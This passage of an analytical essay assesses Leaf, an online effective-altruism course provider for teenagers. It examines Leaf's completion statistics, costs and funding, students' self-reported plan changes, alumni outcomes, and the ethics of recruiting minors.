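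The mathematics course was the most popular in early 2024, with five times as many applications as the AI course and ten times as many as the history course. If each student applied for only one course, that is about 1,200 applications for mathematics, 240 for AI and 120 for history. Harris said this restored his optimism about subject-specific courses. But history is also a school subject and it came last, so the figures are better evidence that mathematics appeals to the teenagers Leaf reaches than that courses based on school subjects generally do. Harris suspected, however, that some would-be history students had switched to mathematics.

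### How many finish

For winter 2026, Leaf accepted 11.2% of 3,901 applicants, or about 437 people. Of these, 368 enrolled and 320 earned a certificate. That is 87% of those who enrolled, a figure Leaf is proud of, and 73% of those accepted. The 87% better measures how well the course keeps students once they start, but the 73% is more useful to a funder who wants to know how many offers lead to a finished course.

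The choice also affects how much Leaf seems to have improved. In the previous cohort, 68% of students earned a certificate, and Leaf credits the rise to clearer communication with students and smoother handling of their weekly work. Every course improved by at least ten percentage points, so one unusually good course can't explain the rise. But a smaller share of accepted students enrolled in winter 2026, and some of those who turned down a place might otherwise have started and dropped out. Measured against everyone accepted, completion rose from about 63% to 73%, which is still a good result but only about half the improvement in the headline figures.

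Leaf reports a lower completion rate for summer 2026, 76%, probably because it switched from counting students who enrolled to counting everyone accepted. It doesn't say what the 76% is a percentage of, but it accepted 13.5% of 3,580 applicants, or about 483 people, and 364 certificates is about 75% of that. If the 76% referred to students who enrolled, nearly everyone accepted must have taken up their place, which would be surprising after 84% did in winter. If Leaf did switch, completion rose slightly, from 73% to about 75% of those accepted.

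Growth in the number of taught students is harder to measure because Leaf has changed its tiers. Leaf said its 367 students in summer 2025 were about twice as many as the year before. That is right if Leaf was counting only the roughly 200 applicants offered Fellow places in summer 2024, but this seems to leave out that year's Finalists. In all of 2024, about 500 Fellows and Finalists completed a course. Students in the first two cohorts of 2026 earned 684 certificates, which is solid growth from 2024 but much less than a doubling.

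The share of applicants who finish a course at any level has probably fallen. Leaf put it at about a third in summer 2024. Counting both Independent Learners and certificate earners, it was 25% for winter 2026 and 23% for summer. However, Leaf may have counted completions more generously in 2024, and its totals for that year are rough. Boucher gave 1,600 completions for summer 2024 in one place and for the whole year in another. The whole year is more likely, since a third of 3,500 applicants is fewer than 1,200.

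### What it costs, and who pays

The early 2024 courses cost about £30,000. Harris calculated that this was roughly £250 per completed Fellow, or £40 per completion at any level, which implies about 120 Fellows and 750 completions in total. After a reader asked for more data, Leaf put the cost per completed Fellow in spring 2024 at £199. Leaf didn't explain the difference, but it may have counted more Fellows by then or assigned some of the cost to other students.

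In the same reply, Leaf estimated that each hour of students' direct engagement had cost it £5.15, each connection that a Fellow or Finalist made £26, and each "highly engaged EA" £1,237. If the last figure also comes from dividing the whole £30,000, Leaf was counting about 24 highly engaged effective altruists from a single round of five-week courses. How impressive that would be depends a lot on what "highly engaged" means for someone who is still at school, and on how many were already keen when they applied.

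Leaf also tentatively estimated that it produced engagement more cheaply than 80,000 Hours, and connections more cheaply than the Centre for Effective Altruism. But hours of engagement and numbers of connections are poor measures of what Leaf wants to achieve. An hour with an adult choosing between two job offers may matter more than an hour with a 16-year-old who has years to change her mind before her first job.

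For most of this period Leaf relied on a grant that the EA Infrastructure Fund had made in early 2023. The money lasted because Leaf had raised it for a more expensive model and then moved online. The fund's reasons for the grant are not well documented. *June 2023* (Barnes and Zhang, 2023), a report on the fund's grants since the start of 2022, explains only some of them, not including Leaf's. Barnes and Zhang also warned that the fund was short of money, so Leaf could not count on a renewal.

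Parents gave £5,600 towards the early 2024 courses, just under a fifth of the cost, and £16,616 over the whole year. This was not enough to keep Leaf going. Boucher asked for £70,000 to continue and expand in 2025, partly through Manifund, a website where donors can fund projects directly. His Manifund appeal raised nothing. He had contacted several other funders, but none had confirmed support and one had turned him down without feedback. Leaf had enough money left for one more summer cohort. If Leaf closed, he promised to return or donate whatever remained to the EA Infrastructure Fund.

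Carina Initiatives then agreed to fund Leaf's programmes through summer 2026, and has since become its main funder for several years. With this support, Leaf and Non-Trivial plan to reach 1,600 students in their flagship programmes over the next year, about twice as many as graduated in the first nine months of 2026.

Leaf has also started to earn much more from families. Tuition brought in $45,000 in winter 2026, about $10,000 more than the direct cost of running the cohort. In summer it brought in $59,000, about $19,000 more than the direct cost. If 42% of the 368 winter students paid nothing, the rest paid an average of about $211, close to the $200 Leaf quotes to families.

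These figures put the direct cost at about $110 per certificate in both cohorts. That leaves out much of the cost of running an organisation, so it is not directly comparable with the much higher £199 or £250 per Fellow in 2024. Leaf says the surplus helps pay for curriculum development, facilitator training, legal work and insurance, but the two surpluses total only $29,000, which would probably not cover one full-time salary. Leaf's claim of "effectively zero net cost per completer" is therefore true only of the direct costs. With tuition, an extra cohort need not cost donors more, but they still have to pay much of the organisation's running costs.

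### Do students change their plans?

After the winter 2026 courses, 82.5% of students said their views on the most pressing global problems had shifted. Many described careers in AI safety, biosecurity, policy or animal welfare that they hadn't known existed. Students rated how much their career plans had changed at an average of 5.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, and nearly half gave a score above 5.

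The first result is less impressive than it sounds, because a shift in views can be small. A student who moves pandemics from fifth to fourth on her list counts the same as one who gives up a place at medical school to work on them. Five weeks of reading about world problems would probably change most teenagers' opinions at least slightly. Also, if the 82.5% covers only the 320 students who earned certificates, it represents about 264 people, or 60% of everyone Leaf accepted.

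The career score is closer to what Leaf hopes to change. Leaf reports that it "rose from 4.7 to 5.1", but this compares one cohort with the previous one, not the same students before and after a course. Sam, the Head of Courses, thinks part of the rise came from students arriving more open-minded, with fewer set on one degree. If so, better teaching doesn't explain that part of the rise.

Some of the rise could also be chance. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and everyone who earned a certificate answered (about 250 students in summer 2025 and 320 in winter 2026), the standard error of the difference would be about 0.2 points. The rise of 0.4 points is about twice that, which is roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

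Self-reports have other problems. Students are answering people who taught them, gave them feedback and might recommend them for something else, so they have some reason to be generous. A 17-year-old choosing a degree will probably revise her plans several times in a year, with or without a course. Leaf's students are also unusual to begin with, since all of them applied for a course about helping others.

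A comparison group would help with most of this. When Harris compared participants with narrowly rejected applicants after the 2023 residential, the results disappointed him. Leaf now has far more applicants, so it could run a much better version of that study. With 368 students in each group, it could reliably detect a difference of about 0.21 standard deviations, compared with 0.56 for groups of 50. Many rejected applicants take the self-paced course, so the study would mostly measure what a taught place adds, but the taught places are the part that costs money.

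Students for High-Impact Charity, an earlier project in schools, ran 106 workshops in 2018, mostly around Vancouver, for 2,580 people at 40 institutions. *SHIC will suspend outreach operations* (Bullock and Low, 2019) reports that teachers and students gave encouraging feedback, but few students signed up for the advanced programme, and the team wound down its outreach. Leaf has a better chance of holding students' interest because it selects them and keeps them for five weeks. Still, good feedback could be a poor guide to further engagement in Leaf's case too, so it is worth checking what students do as well as what they say.

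### What former students have done

Leaf has begun to track its former students, and its September 2026 announcement lists achievements including dozens of publications, olympiad medals and AI legislation signed into state law. More than 40 alumni have been staff, organisers or fellows at organisations connected with effective altruism or AI safety. Over half of those who reported going to university are at an Ivy League university or one of the global top ten.

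However, the list combines Leaf's alumni with Non-Trivial's, without a breakdown. Non-Trivial has the stronger applicants and gives them months of research experience, so it may account for much of the list. For example, the student who worked on the state law probably came through Non-Trivial, because Leaf taught only UK-based students until January 2026.

Even with a breakdown, it would be hard to say how much either programme contributed. Both select teenagers who are already doing very well, and a student who wins an olympiad medal would probably have won it without a course on cause prioritisation. The jobs and fellowships are more relevant, because few teenagers would find a biosecurity organisation on their own. Leaf and Non-Trivial have mapped more than 500 alumni, so 40 would be about 8% of them. That could be a very good return on a cheap course, but Leaf alone had over 3,000 course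 alumni on its mailing list in 2025, and successful alumni are easier to trace.

### Should anyone recruit teenagers?

Much of the public argument about reaching teenagers has taken place among effective altruists, most of whom would like the movement to grow. They tend to ask whether it works and whether it could backfire. An outsider might first ask whether a movement with contested moral views should be recruiting minors at all.

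One practical objection is that teenagers are a long way from doing useful work. If someone values work 10% less for each year it is delayed, work that starts in five years is worth about 59% as much as the same work now. Students may also lose interest at university, or might have come across the ideas there anyway. But someone who hears about pandemic prevention at 16 can still choose a degree that helps with it, which may no longer be possible at 20.

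Another worry is that teenagers may accept an argument because they admire the person making it, or because they are used to giving the answers their teachers want. The risk is greater when the reading leans one way, as Leaf's does on longtermism. A clumsy introduction could also put off students who would have liked the ideas later.

In 2021, the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team thought that outreach in schools might be very promising, and that organisers should track and reduce the extra risks of working with minors. But it did not think these risks were normally a reason to delay projects or scale them down significantly. The centre exists to support the effective altruism movement, so its judgement is not neutral.

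Leaf has its own evidence that the material can be too much for some students, since Harris reported signs of participants being overwhelmed at the 2022 residential. An online course avoids the risks of looking after teenagers overnight, but nobody is in the room to notice if a student is upset by what she has read about human extinction. Leaf had a safeguarding lead by the time of its appeal for 2025, and it listed "No major disasters!" among its achievements in 2024. That is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out less serious harm, such as a student struggling for a few months.

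In September 2026 Leaf announced that the ordinary and anonymous feedback forms for Non-Trivial's spring programme had brought no reports of harm from content, ideology or interpersonal dynamics. The announcement includes no such statement about Leaf's own courses. Feedback forms may also miss students who find the material distressing, because they may stop attending, so it would be worth asking the 48 students who enrolled in winter 2026 and did not earn a certificate.

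Leaf has been reasonably but not completely open about its connection to effective altruism. It named the movement on its website in 2023, and the consent form for students offered a place that year used the term before the programme began. But Leaf's summer 2026 flyer, which a school in Poole put on its website, doesn't mention it. Many families would not recognise the movement's ideas from a description of "solving global problems", since half of the winter 2026 students had no recent contact with it. Leaf could fix this by adding a sentence to the flyer that names effective altruism.

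Leaf's winter 2026 application form produced about 7,000 newsletter subscriptions for six organisations, including 80,000 Hours, the Center for AI Safety and Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. That is nearly two per applicant, and most of the applicants did not get a place. Leaf estimated that the subscriptions were worth $32,000 to $75,000 to the organisations, which may be more than the cohort paid in tuition.

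Students can choose whether to sign up for newsletters, and everyone who applies, including those rejected, gets free access to the self-paced courses. But a teenager who badly wants a place may suspect that ticking the boxes will help. Leaf could easily deal with this by asking about newsletters after making its decisions, though it would probably collect fewer subscriptions. It also has a financial reason to keep collecting them, because when it was short of money for 2025, it was exploring whether partner organisations would sponsor its courses in return for access to its applicants.
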